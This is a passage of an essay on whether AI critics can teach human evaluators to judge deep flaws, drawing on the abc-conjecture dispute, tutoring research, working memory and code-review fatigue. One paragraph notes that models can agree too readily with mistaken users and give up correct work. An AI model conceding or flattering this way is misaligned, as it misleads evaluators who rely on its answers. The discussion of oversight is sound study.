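To explain the problem in ten pages, Scholze and Stix replaced many of Mochizuki's objects with simpler ones and treated identical copies as the same thing. They acknowledged that readers might accuse them of stripping out "all the interesting mathematics". They replied that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and had been unable, all week, to convince them that the more drastic ones were not allowed. They also said they were certain that restoring all the details would not remove the problem.

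Scholze and Stix raised the objection in this form at the end of the fourth day. By their account, Mochizuki answered on the fifth day that the diagram is consistent up to a certain "blurring", meaning that the theory determines the quantities only approximately. They replied that the blurring would have to be so large that the resulting inequality would be useless.

Mochizuki maintains that Scholze and Stix misunderstood his theory. In his 2025 report, he argues that they criticised a version of their own making and have neither stated precisely nor proved how it relates to the original. It is fair to ask them for that statement and proof, because their certainty that the details make no difference is not an argument that other people can check. But a defender who is right that the details matter should be able to point to one and show how the simplified argument goes wrong without it. Mochizuki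 believes that the published papers and later expositions do this, while Scholze and Stix left Kyoto unconvinced.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects both positions. The proof needs many distinct versions of a structure that carries the arithmetic of a number system. According to Joshi, Mochizuki asserted but did not establish that these versions exist, and Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that they cannot exist. Joshi claims to have constructed them, shown that the factor j² does appear, and so completed the proof. Mochizuki's 2025 report dismisses a series of preprints about these structures as story-telling, similar to ChatGPT's hallucinations.

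So a non-specialist who wants to defer to experts has three incompatible views to choose from. Woit (2018), who described himself as a non-expert, wrote in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Mochizuki did not seem to address the objections effectively. That is a judgment about how well each side argued, which Goldman would call indirect justification. Counting supporters does not help much either. Mochizuki can cite mathematicians who studied the theory closely and accept it, but many of them belong to the community around his institute, and their agreement is informative only if they would have noticed a gap. Mathematicians who side with Scholze and Stix without having studied the theory also add little.

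### A project that could not tell

Project LANA aims to examine the proof without taking sides. ZEN University, an online university in Japan, runs it with mathematicians from Japan and abroad, who began full-scale work in September 2024. They want to write the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They have also discussed the theory with Mochizuki.

The project released an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still do not understand how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result before it. They cannot find a clear explanation in the papers for why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent". They also cannot see how the proof identifies one of several possible outputs of a procedure with the data that the input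 determines.

The members accept that the proof may have a gap, but they are withholding judgment on whether it does or whether they lack "a sufficiently deep understanding". This answer is unusually candid, and an AI developer should want answers like it from evaluators. It also shows how hard the problem is, since these readers had nearly two years and access to the proof's author.

By the formula above, the members should raise their estimate of a fault because they are stuck. How much they should raise it depends on s, the chance that they would be stuck even if the step were sound. With so much preparation, their s ought to be far lower than an outsider's, but they can't know how much understanding the step requires without understanding the step. Their difficulty is also not fully independent evidence for what Scholze and Stix found, because the members already knew of that objection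 when they began.

### Lean as a way to communicate

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) considers Lean more important here for communication than for its usual purpose of verifying proofs. He describes a vicious cycle in which defenders of IUT explain that the disputed part is simple and elementary, and critics find it inconceivable that something so simple could prove such a result, or feel insulted. The critics want a transparent summary before they invest years in a theory that may be wrong, and the defenders reply that nobody can understand the logic rigorously without studying the papers in detail. A precise, computer-checked record of the logic could give outsiders enough confidence to begin studying the theory.

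Mochizuki reports that the same cycle developed, in a friendlier form, when the Kyoto group explained the theory to mathematicians who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially. He says a skeletal piece of Lean code eventually ended the cycle, but that the code helps only readers who already understand the basic set-up and was not ready for public release in April 2026. Project LANA's members were still unsure about the step in July.

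The proposal is promising because nobody can justify a step in Lean by calling it obvious. Whoever writes the disputed step has to specify which objects they are identifying and why that is allowed, which is what the two sides could not agree on in Kyoto. A skeleton is much weaker evidence, because it can assume the disputed point and correctly derive the rest. A complete and faithful Lean proof would establish that the step is sound. If nobody manages to write one, the proof could have a gap, or it could be that no one who knows Lean understands the theory well enough.

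### Where the conjecture stands

The abc conjecture may be settled another way before mathematicians agree about Mochizuki's proof. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced proofs of the conjecture and several other famous results, produced with a colleague and in close collaboration with the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that Alpöge had so far released only the statements in Lean, with every proof replaced by "sorry", the word Lean users write where a proof is missing. Less than three weeks earlier, Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with Claude, and the teams behind Lean certified it a day later. Mathematicians therefore expect the abc proofs to follow.

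A new proof would not show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. As with the Oscar study, the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. An evaluator judging a critique of Mochizuki's argument would still need to understand the disputed step.

### The gap that Wiles accepted

A gap in another famous proof caused no such dispute. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, worked through part of the manuscript that summer and sent Wiles questions about anything unclear. Wiles could answer most of them easily, but one led to a step where the argument did not justify a bound that the proof needed. Wiles came to accept that the gap was real, acknowledged it publicly in December, and repaired the proof in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

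The flaw was hard to find but shallow for Wiles. Katz had also asked about the proof in its own terms, so Wiles could not reply that Katz was criticising some other, simpler proof. Both knew that a satisfactory answer would be an argument for the bound. In Kyoto, Mochizuki did reply, but the two sides disagreed about whether his reply answered the objection.

For people outside the field, both flaws were deep. They could accept the gap in Wiles's proof without understanding it because Wiles admitted it, and an author has a strong incentive not to give up a celebrated result lightly. An AI critic could also question the model that produced the work until that model concedes. But a model's concession is weaker evidence, because models can agree too readily with mistaken users and lose nothing by giving up a correct proof.

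When the evaluator already knows the work's terms, a critic can do as Katz did and ask precise questions in those terms. With a lay evaluator, the critic usually has to simplify, as Scholze and Stix did, because an explanation shortens the inferential distance by leaving things out. The evaluator then needs some way to tell whether the omitted details matter.

In the Oscar case, a lay evaluator can take a detail the explanation left out and work out in a minute whether it changes the conclusion. For example, the comparison with birthday parties omits the fact that the 2001 study matched each performer with a castmate of similar age. Matching by age does not remove the flaw, because a castmate who died at 64 still had no chance to win at 77. In the abc dispute, only someone who already understands the theory can put the missing details back, and the people who claim to understand it disagree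 about whether those details change the conclusion.

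## How fast a person can be taught

The third premise of the argument for teaching is that the lesson fits the time and attention an evaluator has. Some readers of Mochizuki's theory spent years learning what they needed to follow it, but an evaluator may have only an afternoon. Working memory limits how much a person can take in at one sitting, and even someone with perfect concentration needs time to learn. Research on tutoring and practice gives rough estimates of how much time.

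### What a tutor adds to a text

Reading an explanatory critique is much like reading a textbook, because neither can respond to the reader as a tutor can. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews research on adults who teach one student at a time in subjects they know well. These tutors spend much of their time on problems. They demonstrate the steps to a beginner, then let the student attempt each step, indicate whether it was right, and give a hint if the student gets stuck. They help less as the student improves. They also follow up on vague answers. For example, if a student explains only vaguely what happens when a computer starts up, they ask narrower questions until the student gives a better answer.

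In the Oscar example, a tutor could follow the comparison with birthday parties by asking how much of Henry Fonda's life a fair study would count as time lived as a winner. Fonda died about four months after winning, so the right answer is only those last months. If the evaluator answers "all of it", the tutor knows immediately that the explanation has not worked.

Tutors usually know which correct ideas a student still lacks, but rarely know which wrong ideas the student holds. Tutors became more effective when researchers told them what their students had yet to learn, but detailed information about students' misconceptions typically made no difference. Students also ask few questions. Medical students taking a high-stakes physiology course asked their tutors roughly three substantial questions an hour. A critic that relies on the evaluator to ask questions may therefore miss most of what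 the evaluator doesn't understand.

VanLehn concludes that students rarely master a concept or skill from an explanation alone. Even professors who have lectured for years may believe a clear enough explanation will suffice.

### From two standard deviations to less than one

Researchers express the benefit of tutoring as an effect size, which compares the gap between two groups with the ordinary spread of scores among students:

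effect size = (tutored average − untutored average) / standard deviation

In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring had an effect of two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces this claim to dissertations by two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to learn probability or map-making for three weeks, either with a tutor or in an ordinary class. The tutored children scored about two standard deviations higher. But they also took extra quizzes, got feedback on their mistakes and were quizzed again, which added about an hour of teaching a week in Burke's experiment. A third group, taught in a class with similar quizzes and feedback, scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the ordinary classes. That leaves about 0.9 standard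 deviations for the tutoring itself, including any benefit from the tutors' special training.

VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments found an average effect size of 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for computer tutors that respond to each step of a student's work. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) gives 0.31 for programs that respond only to the final answer. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring in schools and found an average effect of 0.42, which fell to 0.16 for American programmes that served at least 1,000 students and used standardised tests.

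| Estimate | Effect size | Where an average student would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's claim for human tutors | 2.00 | 98th percentile |
| VanLehn, human tutors | 0.79 | 79th percentile |
| VanLehn, computer tutors that respond to each step | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Kraft and colleagues, all trials | 0.42 | 66th percentile |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes with at least 1,000 students | 0.16 | 56th percentile |

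An effect of 0.79 standard deviations means that tutoring takes a student from outscoring 50 out of 100 untutored students to outscoring about 79 of them. This is a large benefit, but it does not turn a beginner into an expert.

The higher estimates are probably more relevant to an evaluator judging one flaw. A 1982 analysis that Education Next cites found an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers, but only 0.27 on broad standardised ones. An evaluator faces a very narrow test, because the lesson can cover exactly what the flaw requires. An AI critic can also give each evaluator individual attention, which large tutoring programmes struggle to do.

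Written explanations sometimes do better than these averages suggest. In one set of experiments described on LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* page, four groups with some form of tutoring scored about one standard deviation higher than students who only read a textbook. But VanLehn also describes two experiments in which students who read a text the researchers had written learned as much as the tutored students and finished much sooner. VanLehn is not sure why, but suggests that these readers may have been less tired. An explanatory critique resembles the researchers' text more than the textbook, because the critic writes it for a particular purpose.

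### Seven practice opportunities for each component

Effect sizes show how far tutored students get ahead of others, but not how long someone needs to learn a particular thing. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, come closer to measuring this by counting practice. They divide a subject into knowledge components, each a separately learnable fact, concept or skill. One such component is knowing that multiplication comes before subtraction. A student needs it to work out 30 − 2 × 8, but can get 2 × 8 − 30 right just by working from left to right.

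The study used 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets, from primary school fractions to university physics. The students had typically attended lectures or read about the topic, and then practised with software that gave immediate feedback and explanations. The researchers modelled the probability p of answering correctly after T earlier opportunities to practise a component as

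ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here a is what the student knows when practice begins and b is how much each opportunity adds. Typical students began at about 65% correct and initially gained about 2.5 percentage points per opportunity. They needed about seven opportunities (the median across datasets; the mean is 12) to reach 80%, which the researchers treat as mastery.

Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. A typical student in the lower half for starting knowledge began at 55% and needed 13 opportunities, while one in the upper half began at 75% and needed about four. Among students who started at the same level, a typical slower learner needed about eight opportunities and a typical faster learner about seven. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions in college chemistry courses, found a similar pattern,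 with learning rates nearly independent of how well prepared students were in mathematics.

People may still differ in how fast they learn from an explanation. *Critique of Paper* points out that the study measures starting knowledge after the initial teaching, and that some students are close to mastery as soon as they have been shown how to do a problem. Some of the difference in starting points may therefore come from how quickly people learn from being told, which matters a great deal for a written critique.

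The similarity in learning rates also depends on which answers researchers analyse. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same model to only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In a typical dataset, the estimated variation in learning rates more than doubled. The average learning rate also rose, which suggests that people gain more from their first few attempts than from later ones.

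*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali) studied over 15,000 school students and again found little variation in learning rates between them. But students improved faster on average than in the original study. Putting its estimates into the formula above gives between zero and about eight opportunities to reach 80%, depending on the topic, although the estimated starting levels are very uncertain. Seven is therefore a reasonable number for a rough calculation, but it is not fixed across all human learning.

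### An estimate in hours

Suppose each opportunity takes two minutes, including feedback. This figure is an assumption, not a finding of Koedinger and colleagues. If recognising a flaw requires N new components, then

practice time = N × opportunities per component × 2 minutes

| New components | Well-prepared learner (4 opportunities) | Typical learner (7 opportunities) | Poorly prepared learner (13 opportunities) |
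|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 minutes | 56 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 100 | 13 hours | 23 hours | 43 hours |
| 1,000 | 133 hours | 233 hours | 433 hours |

A typical learner would need about an hour to learn the four ideas behind the flaw in the 2006 Oscar reanalysis, if each idea counts as one component. Twelve components would take most of a working afternoon, 100 would take more than half of a 40-hour week, and 1,000 would take nearly six weeks. In the experiments on AI critiques, the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT spent about 50 minutes on each review, enough to learn three or four new components at this rate. The freelancers checking GPT-4's answers spent about 20 minutes on each question, enough for one component.

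The calculation assumes that components take equally long to learn, that people don't forget them, and that practising one doesn't help with another. It also assumes that someone has already identified the components and prepared good exercises. It leaves out the time spent reading the explanation before practice begins.

The estimate may be much too high, because confirming one flaw can require less than mastery. Students reach mastery when they get 80% of new problems right at the first attempt. An evaluator only has to apply each idea to one piece of work, and can keep the explanation open, reread it and take several attempts. If two opportunities per component were enough, 12 components would take 48 minutes. The party example may be nearly enough by itself for someone to confirm the flaw in the 2001 Oscar study. But an evaluator still needs practice on sound studies as well as flawed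 ones.

The estimate may be too low for long arguments. Suppose confirming a flaw requires 12 components, the evaluator applies each correctly 80% of the time, and errors are independent. The probability of applying all 12 correctly is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Raising accuracy on each component to 95% would increase this to about 54%, but would take about three times as much practice, by the formula Koedinger and colleagues use. Evaluators who check their reasoning should do better than this, because they can catch some of their own errors.

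### Trials of AI tutors

The students in most of these datasets used older educational software. A modern language model can explain the same point in many ways and respond to unexpected answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 165 secondary school students in the UK. When students opened a tutoring session, the platform randomly gave them either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Students tutored by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem correctly than those with a human tutor. The trial was small and exploratory, but human tutors were a demanding comparison.

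Human experts also reviewed every message that LearnLM drafted, so the trial tested the model together with someone who could catch its mistakes. An evaluator learning about a deep flaw from an AI critic has no such expert, because anyone qualified to check the lesson could judge the flaw directly.

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 experiments with 4,193 participants that found that ChatGPT had an average effect of 0.67 on learning outcomes, but calls the evidence on AI tutors in classrooms "thin". An average can also hide large differences in how people use the AI.

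*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI tutoring in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and some without AI. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%.

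When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor essentially eliminated this harm, but the students who had used it did not keep an advantage as large as the one they had in practice. So correct answers given with an AI's help are poor evidence that a person has learned anything.

An AI critic could cause the same problem. Its report usually begins with the verdict, so an evaluator can agree without doing any of the reasoning. To avoid this, the critic could teach the necessary ideas on other examples and give its verdict only after the evaluator has looked for the flaw. This would take longer, and an evaluator who found nothing might have missed the flaw. But finding the right flaw unprompted would be much better evidence than agreeing with a critique.

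### Teaching without an answer key

These experiments taught established subjects such as school mathematics, where teachers know the right answers, unlike in frontier research. The closest example to frontier research is the grandmaster study, which used AlphaZero's moves as the answer key.

Practice helps people because feedback corrects their mistakes. VanLehn points out that computer tutors can give this feedback only if experts can solve the task in advance. When an AI critic teaches an evaluator about a deep flaw, the only answers available to check against may be the critic's own. If the critic is wrong about the flaw, it will mark the evaluator's sound objections as mistakes. More practice would then make the evaluator more likely to repeat the critic's error.

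The critic can avoid some of this by using exercises whose answers other people have already settled. An evaluator could practise on drug studies that statisticians have re-examined, some with immortal time bias and some without, and then apply the idea to the disputed Oscar study without feedback from the critic. This works for known types of flaw. If the idea is new, nobody else has worked through any examples, so the evaluator has to rely on the critic for both the lesson and the marking.

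### What happened when journals trained reviewers

Peer reviewers are more like AI evaluators than schoolchildren are, because they judge research. Schroter and colleagues tested whether short training would help reviewers do this. They added nine major errors and five minor ones to each of three papers, then sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The training barely improved their performance.

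Other attempts to train reviewers have also been disappointing. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* concludes that training and mentoring schemes have had little impact, and suggests that researchers may start reviewing too late in their careers to learn how. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* describes short courses that either failed to raise editors' ratings of reviews or raised them only temporarily.

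These results give reason to doubt that a short general course will produce good evaluators. They are weaker evidence about explanatory critiques, because reviewers had to find the errors without help, and an error that is hard to find may still be shallow. General training also has to prepare reviewers for any error a paper might contain, while a critic can devote the whole lesson to one. A more relevant trial would give reviewers a short lesson on a specific alleged error, make some of the allegations false, and measure how well reviewers could tell which were true.

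### Choosing and preparing evaluators

Developers could avoid much of the teaching by choosing evaluators who already know most of what they need. Figures from Koedinger and colleagues suggest that this would save a lot of time, since a well-prepared learner needs about 1.6 hours to practise 12 components and a poorly prepared one needs about 5.2. Someone who already knows eight of the 12 also has only four to learn. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* offers some further support, citing evidence that editors rate peer reviews more highly when the reviewer has a background in statistics or epidemiology.

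Developers could also train evaluators over months. At ten hours a week, a typical learner could practise 1,000 components in about 23 weeks, not counting lectures, reading or revision. That would rarely be worthwhile for a single flaw, but someone who learned causal inference could use it to judge hundreds of medical studies, and each new flaw might then require only a few more components. Longer, more structured courses might succeed with peer reviewers where short ones have failed, but no trial has tested this proposal.

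Choosing and training evaluators is the most practical answer to the problem of time, and it works best in fields where the same kinds of flaw keep coming up. It works less well when AI systems move into new areas faster than people can train for them, or when a flaw depends on an idea that no person yet knows. Project LANA's mathematicians had not settled the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof even after nearly two years of work. Well-chosen, trained evaluators can start closer to understanding a flaw that depends on an unknown idea, but they would still have to learn the last few ideas from the critic.

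## How much of a long critique fits into one session

An estimate in hours treats ideas as if people could learn them one after another. But to follow a critique of a long program or proof, an evaluator may have to keep too many ideas in mind at once, however much time they have. Evaluators also get tired, and may read the tenth page less carefully than the first.

### The limits of working memory

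Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the beginning of a sentence while they read the end. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can briefly remember about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven only as a rough estimate, and that the real limit is three to five.

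Psychologists count these items in chunks. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as a single unit, such as a familiar word rather than its separate letters. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people memorised either single words or pairs of words they had already learned to associate. When the researchers prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks in both cases, so they remembered more words when the words were paired.

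Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think people have about four slots and forget whatever doesn't fit. Others think people can store any number of items but remember each one less precisely as the number grows. Either way, an evaluator who tries to hold too many facts in mind will lose some or remember them vaguely.

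An evaluator can look up forgotten facts in a written critique, but they still have to combine the facts in their head.

### Seven facts together or twenty one at a time

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s, applies these limits to teaching. Its central measure is element interactivity, the number of elements a learner has to process together to understand any of them. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements takes a long time but puts little load on working memory, because a learner can memorise the symbol for sodium without thinking about chlorine. An equation has fewer parts, but a learner has to consider them together to understand it.

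The theory distinguishes load that belongs to the material from load that its presentation adds. Sweller calls these intrinsic and extraneous load.

Compare two critiques of an online shop. One reports that 20 prices on the website differ from the official price list. The evaluator can check a price, forget it and go on to the next, or give half the list to a colleague. The other critique claims that the shop's refund program can pay a customer twice, for these reasons:

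1. The program asks a payment company to send the refund, and asks again if it gets no reply within two seconds.
2. The company sometimes pays at once but takes three seconds to reply.
3. The program records each request in its main database as soon as it sends it.
4. Before each request, the program looks for an earlier one in a copy of that database.
5. The copy can be up to five seconds out of date.
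6. The company ignores any request with a reference number it has already received.
7. The program gives every request a new reference number.

Each of the seven facts is easy to understand, but none of them alone means that the shop will pay twice, so most readers will have to go back over the list to see how the facts combine. Checking the 20 prices takes longer but puts less load on working memory.

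Poor presentation would add to that load. If the critique called the copy a "replica" in one place and a "secondary" in another, and gave the copy's five-second delay only in an appendix, the reader would have more to keep track of even though the program was no more complicated.

### Measuring the load

Critics of the theory object that load is hard to measure independently of performance. Researchers often ask people to rate their own mental effort, sometimes with a single question. They can also count interacting elements, but the count depends on an estimate of what each learner already knows. If a lesson fails, a defender can say afterwards that the load was too high.

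*Revisiting cognitive load theory* also points to clear experimental evidence against two of the theory's guidelines: that teachers should start with worked examples and gradually reduce their help, and that practising recall doesn't help people learn complex material. Some of this evidence comes from studies of "productive failure", in which learners struggle with a problem before they are taught how to solve it. Asking an evaluator to look for a flaw before reading the critique might therefore be worthwhile despite the extra load.

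Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli avoided part of the measurement problem in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* by testing working memory separately. They planted bugs in changes to a program and asked 50 developers to find them. They also had 45 of the developers memorise letters while doing arithmetic. Developers who remembered more letters tended to find more of the bugs that required combining information from several parts of the code. The correlation was 0.24 for these bugs and −0.01 for the others, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

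As the theory predicts, working memory seemed to matter only when people had to combine facts. But the relationship was modest, and the time people spent reviewing was a stronger predictor of how many bugs they found.

### What the reader already knows

Knowledge reduces the load by turning several facts into one chunk. In the refund critique, facts 3 to 5 together mean that the program's check can miss a request it sent two seconds ago. Facts 6 and 7 together mean that the company can't recognise the second request as a repeat. A reader who has worked this out has only four things to combine: the program asks again after two seconds, the company may already have paid, the program's check can fail, and the company's check can fail.

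An experienced software engineer has seen both failures before and needs only a sentence.

> Retries are not idempotent, and the duplicate check reads from a lagging replica.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The sentence is useless to someone who doesn't know that term or has never heard of a database replica. But the engineer may find the list of seven facts harder to follow than the sentence, because they have to match each fact to something they know and work out whether it adds anything.

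Detailed guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as learners gain knowledge. Educational researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis of the effect, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 people.

So no single critique can suit every evaluator. A critic could start with the engineer's sentence and let the reader open an explanation of each part, or it could first ask the reader a few questions and tailor the critique to the answers. Developers comparing evaluators' judgments would then have to account for the evaluators having read different critiques.

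### How long people can review carefully

The most widely repeated advice on code review is to read slowly and stop after about an hour. Much of it comes from a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. A company that sells code review software ran the study. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer bugs per line when a change was longer than 200 lines or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line program would take five hours to review.

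The one-hour limit is less well supported. The article derives it from maximums of 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour, and adds that concentration generally declines after 60 to 90 minutes. The Cisco data also can't show that size and speed caused reviewers to miss bugs, because long changes may contain more routine code and people may read simple code faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, provide better evidence on speed. They allowed for differences in developers' ability and still found slower reviews removed more bugs. They recommend no more than 200 lines an hour, a rate at which developers caught more than half of the bugs in their code.

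Attention can decline well within an hour. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, five short files to review. They put one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, choosing the order at random. When a bug involving an unchecked special case was in the first file, 61% of participants found it, compared with 36% when it was in the last. For the other bug, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

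Baum and colleagues asked developers to do one short review and then two long ones. On average, developers spent 30 minutes on the first long review and found 3.7 bugs, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. The researchers varied which code came first, so the drop wasn't caused by harder code in the second review. Developers found slightly more bugs per minute in the second review, so they seem to have given up sooner rather than become worse at spotting bugs. The real effect of fatigue may be larger, since only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the short review finished all three.

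### Reviewing long AI output

AI has made long reviews more common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. They asked some of the developers how often various problems occurred compared with before colleagues used AI to write code.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
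|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The reviewer spent extra time understanding a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |

Of the developers who responded, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." These are self-reports, and only about 9% of those invited took part, so the percentages may not represent the whole company.

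Software developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggest that AI-written code is tiring to review partly because the reviewer often has to work out what it is meant to do, which a human author could explain. One developer felt more drained after reading such code for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long. A critique could reduce this load by stating the code's purpose, but the evaluator would then be trusting the critic about that purpose.

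Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI for reviews were no less likely to have trouble keeping up than those who didn't, even though most of them thought it had made their reviews faster and better. This may be because overloaded developers are more likely to turn to AI. But AI comments also take time to read, and 89% of those who described how they responded to AI comments said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

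Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

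Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers got used to approving AI code, but acknowledge that the code may have improved. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Better code could also explain this, because it would give reviewers less to comment on. Still, an evaluator who has read 50 correct critiques may read the next one less carefully, whether or not the critic deserves that trust.

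### Splitting a critique into parts

Dividing the work is an obvious way to reduce the load. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed two changes to a computer game either mixed together or separately. The group that reviewed them separately raised one false alarm in total, and the other group raised six. The effect size was 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers call medium. But splitting the changes did not help people find more bugs (17 against 20, out of a possible 42 in each group) or better understand the purpose of the changes. The code was only about 100 lines long, so splitting might help more with longer work.

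The order of the parts may also matter. Most review tools list files alphabetically. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 58% said this made them switch context more. Many wanted tools to group files that depend on one another. Baum and colleagues tested orders that kept related code together but could not establish that they helped. A critic can still easily group related points, for instance by putting the three facts about the database next to each other.

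Worked examples give beginners a complete solution to study, so they don't have to hold a goal in mind while searching for a way to reach it. Examples that contain an error seem especially relevant to critiques. According to *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), people learn more from these examples when someone explains the error or prompts them to explain it themselves. A diagram can help by showing relationships that the reader would otherwise have to hold in working memory. For the refund program, a timeline of one invented case serves as both a worked example and a diagram.

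| Time | Program | Payment company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Finds no earlier request, sends one and records it | Pays the customer |
| 2 seconds | Has no reply, finds no earlier request in the outdated copy, and sends another with a new number | Pays the customer again |
| 3 seconds | Receives the reply to the first request | – |

Spacing the work over several sessions lets people rest, and learners generally remember material longer if they return to it after a break. But an evaluator who stops halfway through an argument may have forgotten the first half by the next day. It would be safer to stop where the critic can sum up the argument so far in a sentence or two, and to begin the next session by asking the evaluator to recall that summary.

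Explanatory notes may also narrow what people look for. In the Cisco study, reviewers found hardly any bugs in code that its authors had annotated beforehand. The authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only what the notes mentioned. The researchers read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked elsewhere in the code. Randomly assigning notes to reviewers would be a better test.

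### When the flaw is in the combination

Seven evaluators could each confirm one fact about the refund program without any of them noticing that it can pay twice, because seeing that requires someone to put the facts together. Similarly, each conversion in the diagram that Scholze and Stix drew in Kyoto may look reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency appears only when someone follows a number around the whole loop.

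Long work makes such flaws harder to find. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, the short change contained one bug that developers could find only by considering several parts of the code together, and they found it 76% of the time. In the two long changes, they found only 35% and 21% of such bugs. Those bugs may have been harder for other reasons, but developers also had more code to search and more possible connections to consider.

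A critic can present the connections directly, as the timeline does, but turning facts into chunks can remove a detail the evaluator needs to reject a false claim. Suppose the database copy is never more than one second out of date. When the program checks it after two seconds, the copy shows the first request, so the program does not send another and the customer receives one refund. An evaluator who remembers only that "the program checks an outdated copy" would accept the critic's claim here too. To reject it, they must compare the delay in fact 5 with the two-second wait in fact 1, even if the critic explained those facts in different parts of the lesson.

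## Overturning a confident wrong belief

An evaluator can have the time and attention to follow every step of a critique and still reject it because it conflicts with something they already believe. The fourth premise of the argument for teaching is that people give up such beliefs when the beliefs are wrong. Someone who has never thought about how to compare lifespans has to learn one new idea to see the flaw in the Oscar study, while someone who is sure that a fair study measures every life from birth also has to give up that belief.

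### Missing knowledge and wrong knowledge

Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* distinguishes learners whose knowledge is missing or incomplete, who only need to add to it, from learners whose knowledge conflicts with what they have to learn. The latter need conceptual change, which replaces or reorganises what they believe. Shtulman (2014) illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. Astronomers could add Neptune to a system they already understood, but people had to rethink the whole system to accept that the Earth goes round the sun.

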